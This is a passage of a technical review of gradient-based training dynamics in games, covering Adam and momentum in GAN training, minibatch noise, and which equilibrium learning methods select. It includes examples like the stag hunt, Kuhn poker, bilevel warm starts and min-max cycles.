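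*Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games* reaches this prediction but explains it as if $K$ were positive. It says each player raises its opponent's gradient norm and recommends lowering $K$ to weaken that effect. But $K$ is negative in all the GAN settings for which it tabulates scores, so the interaction terms already reduce the gradient norms. Lowering $K$ strengthens that reduction, so the recommendation is the same for either sign of $K$.

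Very close to an equilibrium, the gradients are so small that $\varepsilon$ dominates the denominator. Adam then acts like ordinary momentum with step size $h/\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\rho$ no longer matters and the delay is positive again. For eigenvalues $p \pm qi$, the paper's exact stability condition implies that $h$ cannot exceed $\sqrt\varepsilon/q$, whatever $\beta$ is. This limit rises with $\varepsilon$ and is 0.0001 when $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ and $q = 1$. The local convergence theorem and the modified game with negative $K$ therefore describe different stages of training, and a GAN whose gradients stay large may never reach the stage the theorem covers.

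### Gradient norms and image quality

The Adam experiments used Wasserstein GANs with either residual networks (ResNets) or plain convolutional networks (CNNs). The data were CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another image collection, at a resolution of 64 × 64. Both players used a learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$ and batches of 64 images. For every combination of network and dataset, lower $\beta$ and higher $\rho$ gave lower average gradient norms, as predicted. The table compares $K$ with the final Inception Scores.

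| $\beta$ | $\rho$ | $K$ | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, STL-10 | CNN, CIFAR-10 | CNN, STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | −16 | 4.16 | 4.45 | 4.94 | 6.78 |
| 0 | 0.9 | −18 | 7.02 | 6.45 | 6.80 | 7.59 |
| −0.3 | 0.9 | −18.5 | 7.09 | 7.18 | 7.01 | 7.79 |
| −0.5 | 0.9 | −18.7 | 7.00 | 6.88 | 6.76 | 7.52 |
| 0 (as stated) | 0.3 | −0.9 | 6.27 | 5.57 | 6.28 | 6.54 |

(The last row may really have used $\beta = -0.3$, which would make $K$ about −1.3. The paper says that it varied $\rho$ at $\beta = 0$, but its scores for $\rho = 0.9$ in that comparison almost exactly match those for $\beta = -0.3$.)

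Most of the improvement comes from lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0. Going from 0 to −0.3 helps less, and the gain is clearly larger than the reported spread only for the ResNet on STL-10. Scores fall in all four cases when $\beta$ is lowered further, from −0.3 to −0.5.

The sizes of these effects correspond poorly to the changes in $K$. Changing $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0 lowers $K$ by only 2, while changing $\rho$ from 0.3 to 0.9 lowers it by about 17. Yet the change in $\beta$ has the larger effect on both ResNet results and on the CNN trained on CIFAR-10. In those three cases the last row also beats the first, although its $K$ is much closer to zero. If $K$ were the main influence on image quality, the last row should have been the worst.

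Minibatch noise may be part of the reason. It inflates the running average of squared gradients, which has much the same effect as a larger $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is large, the correction is proportional to $(1+\beta)/(1-\beta)$ instead of $K$. This factor is 3 at $\beta = 0.5$, 1 at 0 and ⅓ at −0.5, which fits the sharp improvement followed by a plateau. The large-$\varepsilon$ limit would not explain why $\rho$ matters, so the actual behaviour may lie between the two limits.

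Earlier experiments by Feng and colleagues support the same conclusion. They trained a ResNet Wasserstein GAN on CIFAR-10 with the same learning rate and batch size, updating each player once per iteration. Average squared gradients and FID were lower, and Inception Scores higher, with lower $\beta$ and with alternating rather than simultaneous updates. An original GAN trained on MNIST also had smaller gradients with lower $\beta$ and with alternating updates, and some of its simultaneous runs failed completely. These experiments used Adam rather than the heavy-ball method in the theory. Adam multiplies each new gradient by $1-\beta$, so changing $\beta$ does not greatly change the overall speed, which removes one confounding factor. But the heavy-ball formula does not include Adam's denominator, so the experiments are only an indirect test of its prediction.

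The Adam paper also reports FID for a self-attention GAN trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Lower $\beta$ generally gave lower gradient norms and better (lower) FID. An optimistic version of Adam did better than ordinary Adam with $\beta \ge 0$, but no better than Adam with negative $\beta$. In a sweep over 25 combinations of $\beta$ and $\rho$, gradients were smaller and FID was lower where $\beta$ was low and $\rho$ was high.

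In all these experiments, small gradients are only correlated with good images. Both may be signs of a stable run, because a failing GAN often has large gradients and poor images. Small gradients can also accompany bad images, for example when a confident discriminator gives the generator almost no signal. The Adam paper compares its result to the tendency of flat minima to generalise better, but it uses "flat" to mean a small gradient norm rather than low sharpness, which none of the experiments measured.

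### Noise that the players pass to each other

Both momentum analyses assume exact gradients. Monzio Compagnoni, Orvieto and colleagues (2024), in *SDEs for Minimax Optimization*, add minibatch noise by replacing the flow with a *stochastic differential equation*, a flow that random shocks disturb continuously. For plain simultaneous steps it is

$$dw = -\xi(w)\,dt + \sqrt{h\,\Sigma(w)}\;dW,$$

where $\xi$ is the simultaneous gradient, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the gradient noise and $W$ is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. Over a fixed stretch of training, averages under this equation match those of the algorithm to within an error of order $h$.

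That error includes the discretisation drift, which can matter over a long run. Suppose each player's gradient in the damped rotation has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The players never settle exactly. According to the equation, their mean squared distance from the equilibrium levels off at $h\sigma^2/p$, but for the actual steps it levels off at

$$\frac{2h\sigma^2}{2p - h(p^2+q^2)}.$$

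At the learning rate that converges fastest, about 0.089, the actual figure is exactly twice the predicted one. As the learning rate approaches its stability limit, the actual figure grows without bound. The drift therefore amplifies noise even in a game where noiseless steps converge.

*Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (2025) describes a similar contrast for a different family of learning rules. In strongly monotone games, the symmetric part of the game Jacobian always pulls the players towards the equilibrium, so they stay near it, though they spread out more with larger steps or more noise. Null-monotone games have no such pull, and noise tends to drive the players away from the equilibrium.

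Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues also analyse the *extragradient* method. The players take a trial step of size $s$, compute their gradients there, and apply these gradients from their original position. To first order, this replaces $f$ with

$$f - \frac s2\big(\|\nabla_x f\|^2 - \|\nabla_y f\|^2\big).$$

The added term has the opposite sign to the drift of simultaneous steps, and a trial step of $s = h/2$ would cancel it. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues focus on much longer trial steps, of order $\sqrt h$. With $h = 0.01$ and $s = 0.1$, the term is 20 times as strong as the drift.

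Looking further ahead (a larger $s$) damps rotation faster but makes the update noisier. For $f = xy$ with constant noise, the mean squared distance from the equilibrium levels off at $h\sigma^2(1+s^2)/s$. With $h = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 1$, this is about 0.10 for $s = 0.1$, 0.02 for $s = 1$ and 0.05 for $s = 5$. Increasing $s$ up to 1 improves both speed and final accuracy, but increasing it further improves speed and reduces accuracy. A negative $s$ can be faster in games that resemble minimisation more than rotation, where each player's own curvature exceeds the strength of their interaction.

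Descending $\tfrac12\|\xi\|^2$ directly does better in the $xy$ example, where its mean squared distance levels off at 0.01, but like consensus optimisation, it can draw the players towards bad stationary points. With either method, gradually reducing the step size can remove the remaining error. Both can also converge with a small constant step if the noise vanishes at the equilibrium.

Noise can also limit learning when one player has a much easier problem than the other. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (2026) studies games in which the maximising player's gradient is large whenever it is far from its best reply. The paper constructs a game in which the minimising player controls two kinds of coordinate. One runs along a region of constant slope, where small steps make slow progress. The other is coupled to the maximising player and is affected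 by the noise in that player's updates.

Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues leave momentum and adaptive methods to later work, so their equations cannot be used to test whether $K$ remains the right quantity for noisy GAN training. The closest result, for a single loss, is in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2026), which splits Adam's average correction into a full-batch term and five noise terms, and predicts that the preferred $\beta$ and $\rho$ change with the batch size. If something similar holds in games, settings that work well with batches of 64 images may not be best for much larger batches.

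## Which outcome is selected when a game has many

With a single loss, implicit regularisation selects among solutions with equal loss. In a game, the equilibria can differ in each player's payoff, and training may not reach any of them. It is also less clear what "simple" or "flat" would mean. A simple equilibrium could be one with small parameters, or one where the players randomise as evenly as possible. A flat equilibrium could be one where a player loses little if the opponent makes a mistake. Some learning methods favour outcomes in each of these senses, but this does not always benefit the players.

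### The equilibrium nearest the start

Suppose $x = (x_1, x_2)$ minimises and $y$ maximises

$$f(x, y) = y\,(x_1 + 2x_2 - 5).$$

Every point with $y = 0$ and $x_1 + 2x_2 = 5$ is an equilibrium, so $x$ has the same line of solutions as in the regression problem with one equation and two unknowns. The gradient with respect to $x$ is $y\,(1, 2)$, so $x$ can move only along the direction $(1, 2)$, as in regression. If the players start at zero, the only equilibrium they can reach is $x = (1, 2)$, which has the smallest norm.

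Whether the players reach this equilibrium depends on the method. With a learning rate of 0.1, each simultaneous step increases their squared distance to it by 5%, so they spiral away. Alternating steps keep them on a closed curve around it. Extragradient steps, with a trial step of the same size, reduce the squared distance by 4.75% each time, so the players converge to the equilibrium. All three methods confine $x$ to the same direction, but only extragradient selects an equilibrium.

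Zhang and Yu (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games*, show that in every bilinear zero-sum game, gradient steps, extragradient, optimistic steps and momentum all leave one part of the starting point unchanged, so if they converge, they converge to the equilibrium nearest the start. *A Tight and Unified Analysis of Gradient-Based Methods* (2019) proves that extragradient converges in bilinear games with many equilibria if its steps are small enough.

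The players' average position can converge even when their positions do not. Xue and Bailey (2026) report in *Implicit Midpoint Gradient Descent* that, under alternating steps, the average position approaches an equilibrium at a rate proportional to $1/T$ after $T$ steps. In this game the average of $x$ also lies along $(1, 2)$, so it approaches the same minimum-norm point that the players keep circling.

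Flatness does not affect which equilibrium is selected, because the game Jacobian is the same at every point. The parametrisation matters, as it does with a single loss. If $x_1 = u_1^2$, $x_2 = u_2^2$ and the players follow the flow on $u_1$, $u_2$ and $y$ from $x_1 = x_2 = 0.01$, they circle the equilibrium at about $(0.16, 2.42)$, the same point that gradient flow reached in the regression problem.

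### A safe outcome that pays less

In a *stag hunt*, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does. A hunter who chooses stag gets 4 if the other does too and 0 otherwise. It is an equilibrium for both to choose stag, and also for both to choose hare, but both players prefer the first.

Let $p$ and $q$ be the two players' probabilities of hunting stag. The first player's expected payoff is $4pq + 3(1-p)$, and the second's is the same with $p$ and $q$ exchanged. If both players follow the gradients of their own payoffs, then

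$$\dot p = 4q - 3, \qquad \dot q = 4p - 3,$$

with both probabilities kept between 0 and 1. The sum $p + q$ moves away from $\tfrac32$ while the difference $p - q$ shrinks, so the players end up hunting stag if $p + q$ starts above $\tfrac32$ and hare if it starts below. The starting points above this line form a triangle in the corner of the unit square, with an area of one eighth. From uniformly drawn starts, gradient ascent therefore finds the better equilibrium only 12.5% of the time.

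This is a potential game, and the players are jointly climbing a single function:

$$\Phi = 4pq - 3p - 3q.$$

The dynamics are ordinary gradient ascent, but on a function that neither player wants to maximise. The function's value is 0 when both hunt hare and $-2$ when both hunt stag, although their total payoff is 6 in the first case and 8 in the second. If each player instead followed the gradient of the total payoff, the dividing line would move to $p + q = \tfrac34$, and about 72% of starting points would lead to stag.

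Even a shared payoff would thus not guarantee the best outcome. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, makes the related point that treating a common-payoff game as one optimisation problem preserves the best achievable value but loses the information about which of several optimal joint actions separate learners will choose.

The hare equilibrium is more robust to mistakes, because hunting hare remains the best choice until the partner hunts stag with a probability above ¾, while hunting stag stops being the best choice once the partner hunts hare with a probability above ¼. Game theorists call the hare equilibrium *risk-dominant* and the stag equilibrium *payoff-dominant*. Garrido-Merchán lists the selection of risk-dominant equilibria among the known effects of noisy independent learning. Noise may favour the hare equilibrium because a random shock has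 to move the players at least 1.06 from the hare corner to reach the dividing line, but only 0.35 from the stag corner.

Whether the favoured outcome counts as flat depends on the measure. Each player's payoff is linear in its own probability, so its own curvature is zero at both equilibria. A change in the partner's behaviour has no effect on a hare hunter's payoff but a large effect on a stag hunter's, so by that measure the hare equilibrium is flatter. The gradient norm ranks them the other way round: each player's own gradient has size 3 at the hare equilibrium and 1 at the stag equilibrium. (The gradients need not vanish there, because neither probability can go below 0 or above 1.)

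The figure of one eighth also depends on which parameters the players adjust. Suppose they start at $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.95$. If they adjust their probabilities directly, they end up hunting hare, because $p + q$ is only 1.45. If each player instead adjusts the log-odds of its probability, as a network with a sigmoid output would, $q$ falls slowly because it is close to 1. That gives $p$ time to rise, and both players end up hunting stag.

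### Equilibria with the same value

In a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, all equilibria give a player the same payoff against a perfect opponent, but players can behave differently from one equilibrium to another. In *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, Leal (2026) used small games with known sets of equilibria to test which equilibria standard game-solving algorithms reach.

The algorithms differed from plain gradient descent. *Regularised Nash Dynamics* (R-NaD) pulls each update towards a reference strategy and regularly resets that reference to the current strategy. *CFR+* tracks how much better each action would have done, plays actions in proportion to these regrets, and returns an average of the strategies it has played.

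In one game, the first player can use any strategy of the form

$$(p,\; 2p,\; 1-3p), \qquad 0 \le p \le \tfrac13,$$

without losing anything against a perfect opponent. R-NaD chose $p = 0.218$, which gives the three probabilities the highest possible entropy, meaning that they are as evenly spread as the equilibrium allows. CFR+ chose $p = 0.275$. More computation did not bring it closer: its choice moved from 0.272 to 0.283 as the number of iterations rose from 2,000 to 200,000. In games whose equilibria were arranged symmetrically, the two algorithms agreed.

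Leal then randomly generated 180 asymmetric games. Both algorithms converged in 162 of them. R-NaD found the maximum-entropy equilibrium in all 162, while CFR+ found one with lower entropy in 94% of them. A common explanation for CFR+'s behaviour is that its family of algorithms replaces negative regrets with zero, which stops some actions from being used. But when Leal removed this step from the original CFR algorithm, the selected equilibrium moved even further from maximum entropy, so the explanation is probably wrong.

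R-NaD's bias in selecting equilibria resembles the minimum-norm bias. The maximum-entropy equilibrium is also the one nearest to a uniform starting strategy in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Leal conjectures that R-NaD always finds the equilibrium nearest its initial reference by this measure. In Kuhn poker, a simplified game with three cards, changing the initial reference changed which equilibrium R-NaD reached, but the result matched the prediction only roughly.

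The choice of equilibrium can matter against weak opponents. In Kuhn poker, the R-NaD strategy did at least as well as the CFR+ strategy against all 25 opponents that folded or called too often. The largest difference was 0.018, which Leal considers small, though it is about a third of the size of the game's value, $-1/18$. In two of the non-poker games, CFR+ was better against 17 of the 25 opponents, and the differences were at most 0.008. High entropy therefore does not always help against weak or unpredictable opponents, and the evidence that it helps comes from a single card game.

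### When one player remembers the other's past

In a *bilevel* problem, an outer player chooses parameters $u$, and an inner player minimises its own loss given $u$. The outer player's loss depends on the inner player's solution. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) lists GANs as one example, with the generator as the outer player and the discriminator as the inner one.

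If the inner problem has many solutions, the outcome depends on how the inner player is trained after each change in $u$. A *cold start* trains it from scratch each time, whereas a *warm start* continues from its current parameters. When both losses are quadratic and the outer loss depends on $u$ only through the inner solution, Vicol and colleagues prove that a cold start from zero leads to the outer solution nearest the outer player's starting point. The theorem requires the inner player to converge each time and the outer player to use exact gradients. *Test like you Train in Implicit Deep Learning* (2023) points out that their analysis leaves out cold starts in which the inner player takes only a fixed number of steps.

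The minimum-norm bias thus extends to the outer player, but a warm start can select a different solution. Suppose the outer player alternates between two training sets, and the inner player must satisfy $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ for the first and $w_1 = 3$ for the second. With a cold start from zero, the inner player finds $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 0)$ in turn, and neither solution satisfies both equations. With a warm start, it moves each time to the nearest solution of the current equation. It converges to $(3, 1)$, which satisfies both equations, so its parameters retain information about the training set it isn't currently using.

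Vicol and colleagues demonstrated this with *dataset distillation*, where the outer player designs a tiny artificial training set that should teach the inner player to classify real data. They distilled the handwritten digits of MNIST into either one or ten artificial images and measured the classifier's accuracy on the real digits:

| Inner training | One artificial image | Ten artificial images |
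|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 30.7% | 89.1% |
| Warm start | 90.8% | 97.5% |
| New classifier trained on the final warm-start images | 12.9% | 17.1% |

The warm-start classifier did well because it had learned from the whole sequence of artificial images. The final images alone were nearly useless for training a new classifier, so the warm-start classifier's accuracy is a badly misleading measure of their quality. Vicol and colleagues warn that tuning hyperparameters with a warm start can similarly overfit the validation set.

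Approximating the outer gradient can also change which solution is reached. In a regression task with 13 adjustable training points and only one real point to fit, many settings of the adjustable points were equally good. Better approximations led to solutions with smaller norms. Crude approximations, which largely left out the directions in which the inner loss curves only slightly, led to solutions with larger norms that fitted the real point just as well.

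GAN training normally warm-starts the discriminator from its previous weights. The discriminator may therefore retain information about earlier generators, in which case the outcome depends on the sequence of generators as well as the final one. This is an inference from simpler problems; Vicol and colleagues did not test it on GANs.

### Very wide networks

For a single loss, very wide networks can often fit their training data without moving far from their starting weights. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, prove a similar result for some zero-sum games between two-layer networks. Each player's own part of the loss must be strongly convex in its network's outputs, and the part that links the players must be bilinear in the two networks' outputs. With suitable random starting weights and smooth activation functions, alternating gradient steps approach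 a Nash equilibrium with high probability and stay within a bounded region around the start.

The bound on the players' movement does not show that they reach the *nearest* equilibrium. It also holds only for extremely wide networks. The required width grows with the cube of the number of training examples, so doubling the data requires networks eight times as wide. For a single loss, the required width grows only in proportion to the data. The theorem doesn't cover simultaneous steps, which can diverge in games of this kind.

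These assumptions also avoid the problem of the stag hunt. Under strong convexity, the many equilibrium weights all give the same outputs on the training data and differ only in what the networks do on other inputs. The choice among them is therefore similar to the one in supervised learning. General games don't have this structure, and their equilibria can differ on the training data too.

### Training that never settles

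So far, the players have had equilibria to choose from. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, add a small term to the game $xy$ to produce one that has none:

$$f(x, y) = xy + \varepsilon\big(\tfrac12y^2 - \tfrac14y^4\big),$$

with $x$ minimising, $y$ maximising and $\varepsilon$ small and positive. Along the flow, $x^2 + y^2$ changes at the rate $2\varepsilon(y^2 - y^4)$. On a circle of radius $r$, $y^2$ averages $\tfrac12r^2$ and $y^4$ averages $\tfrac38r^4$, so the average rate is

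$$\varepsilon\big(r^2 - \tfrac34r^4\big).$$

This is positive if $r^2$ is below $\tfrac43$ and negative if it is above. The players therefore approach a cycle with a radius of about 1.15, whether they start inside or outside it. Both gradients vanish only at the origin, which repels the players.

Hsieh and colleagues prove that several methods share this problem. If the step sizes shrink to zero at a suitable rate, simultaneous, alternating, extragradient and optimistic steps all eventually follow the flow. An attracting cycle of the flow therefore traps all of them with high probability if they start close enough to it and their first steps are small. Extragradient converges in the game $xy$, but a tiny change to that game can remove this advantage. For a single loss, the same theory implies that training ends among points where the gradient is zero.

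A cycle can also prevent the players from reaching a stable point. Another game that Hsieh and colleagues study has a stable point near $(0.08, 0.41)$ with two cycles around it. The inner cycle repels the players and the outer one attracts them, so players who start outside the inner cycle end up on the outer one. The stable point is not a local Nash equilibrium, although Hsieh and colleagues call it desirable. The second derivative of $f$ with respect to $y$ is about 0.37 there, so the player who controls $y$ could do better by moving alone. Averaging the positions doesn't solve the problem, because the average can settle where neither gradient is zero.

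Policy-gradient methods, which learn from rewards, can also fail to converge to a Nash equilibrium, even when they start near one. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues give examples in games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

Could a better algorithm always converge to something reasonable? In *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (2020), Letcher proves that it could not, because some games have no satisfactory outcome to converge to. The following game shows how this can happen:

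$$L_1 = \tfrac14x^4 - \tfrac12x^2 + xy, \qquad L_2 = \tfrac14y^4 - \tfrac12y^2 - xy.$$

If its opponent stayed at zero, each player would settle at 1 or $-1$. But the only point where both gradients vanish is the origin, which is a local *maximum* of each player's loss in its own parameter. An algorithm that avoids such maxima has nowhere to converge. Under the flow,

$$\frac{d}{dt}(x^2+y^2) = 2\big(x^2+y^2-x^4-y^4\big),$$

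which is positive inside the circle of radius 1 (except at the origin) and negative outside the circle of radius $\sqrt2$. From any other start, the players therefore approach the ring between these circles and keep moving there for ever.

With a single loss, this can't happen if the loss grows without limit in every direction, because it must then have a minimum. In a game, the same condition on each player's loss doesn't rule it out, because adding $y^4$ to $L_1$ and $x^4$ to $L_2$ makes both losses grow in every direction without changing either player's gradient.

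### A bias without minima

When training follows a cycle, it has no final point whose norm or sharpness could be compared with those of other points, so a preference among minima cannot select an outcome. The result depends on when training stops. On the cycle in Hsieh and colleagues' first game, for example, $f$ rises and falls between about $-0.67$ and $0.67$ twice per lap.

Finite steps still have a systematic effect, but it is on the size of the cycle. To first order in a small constant learning rate $h$, simultaneous steps in that game change the squared radius from $\tfrac43$ to

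$$\tfrac43\Big(1 + \frac h\varepsilon\Big),$$

while extragradient steps change it to $\tfrac43(1 - h/\varepsilon)$. With $h = \varepsilon/2$, the squared radius is 2 for simultaneous steps and $\tfrac23$ for extragradient. If $h$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, extragradient removes the cycle and the players converge to the origin. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Hsieh and colleagues, because shrinking steps eventually fall below $\varepsilon$. It isn't a good outcome for $y$ either: the origin is a local minimum of $f$ in $y$, and $y$ is trying to maximise $f$.

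Hsieh and colleagues leave open whether such cycles occur in large GANs. Most of the trained GANs that Berard and colleagues examined seemed close to stable points, so it may still make sense to ask which stable points training tends to reach. But they examined the best-performing parameters, which runs that keep cycling may be less likely to produce.
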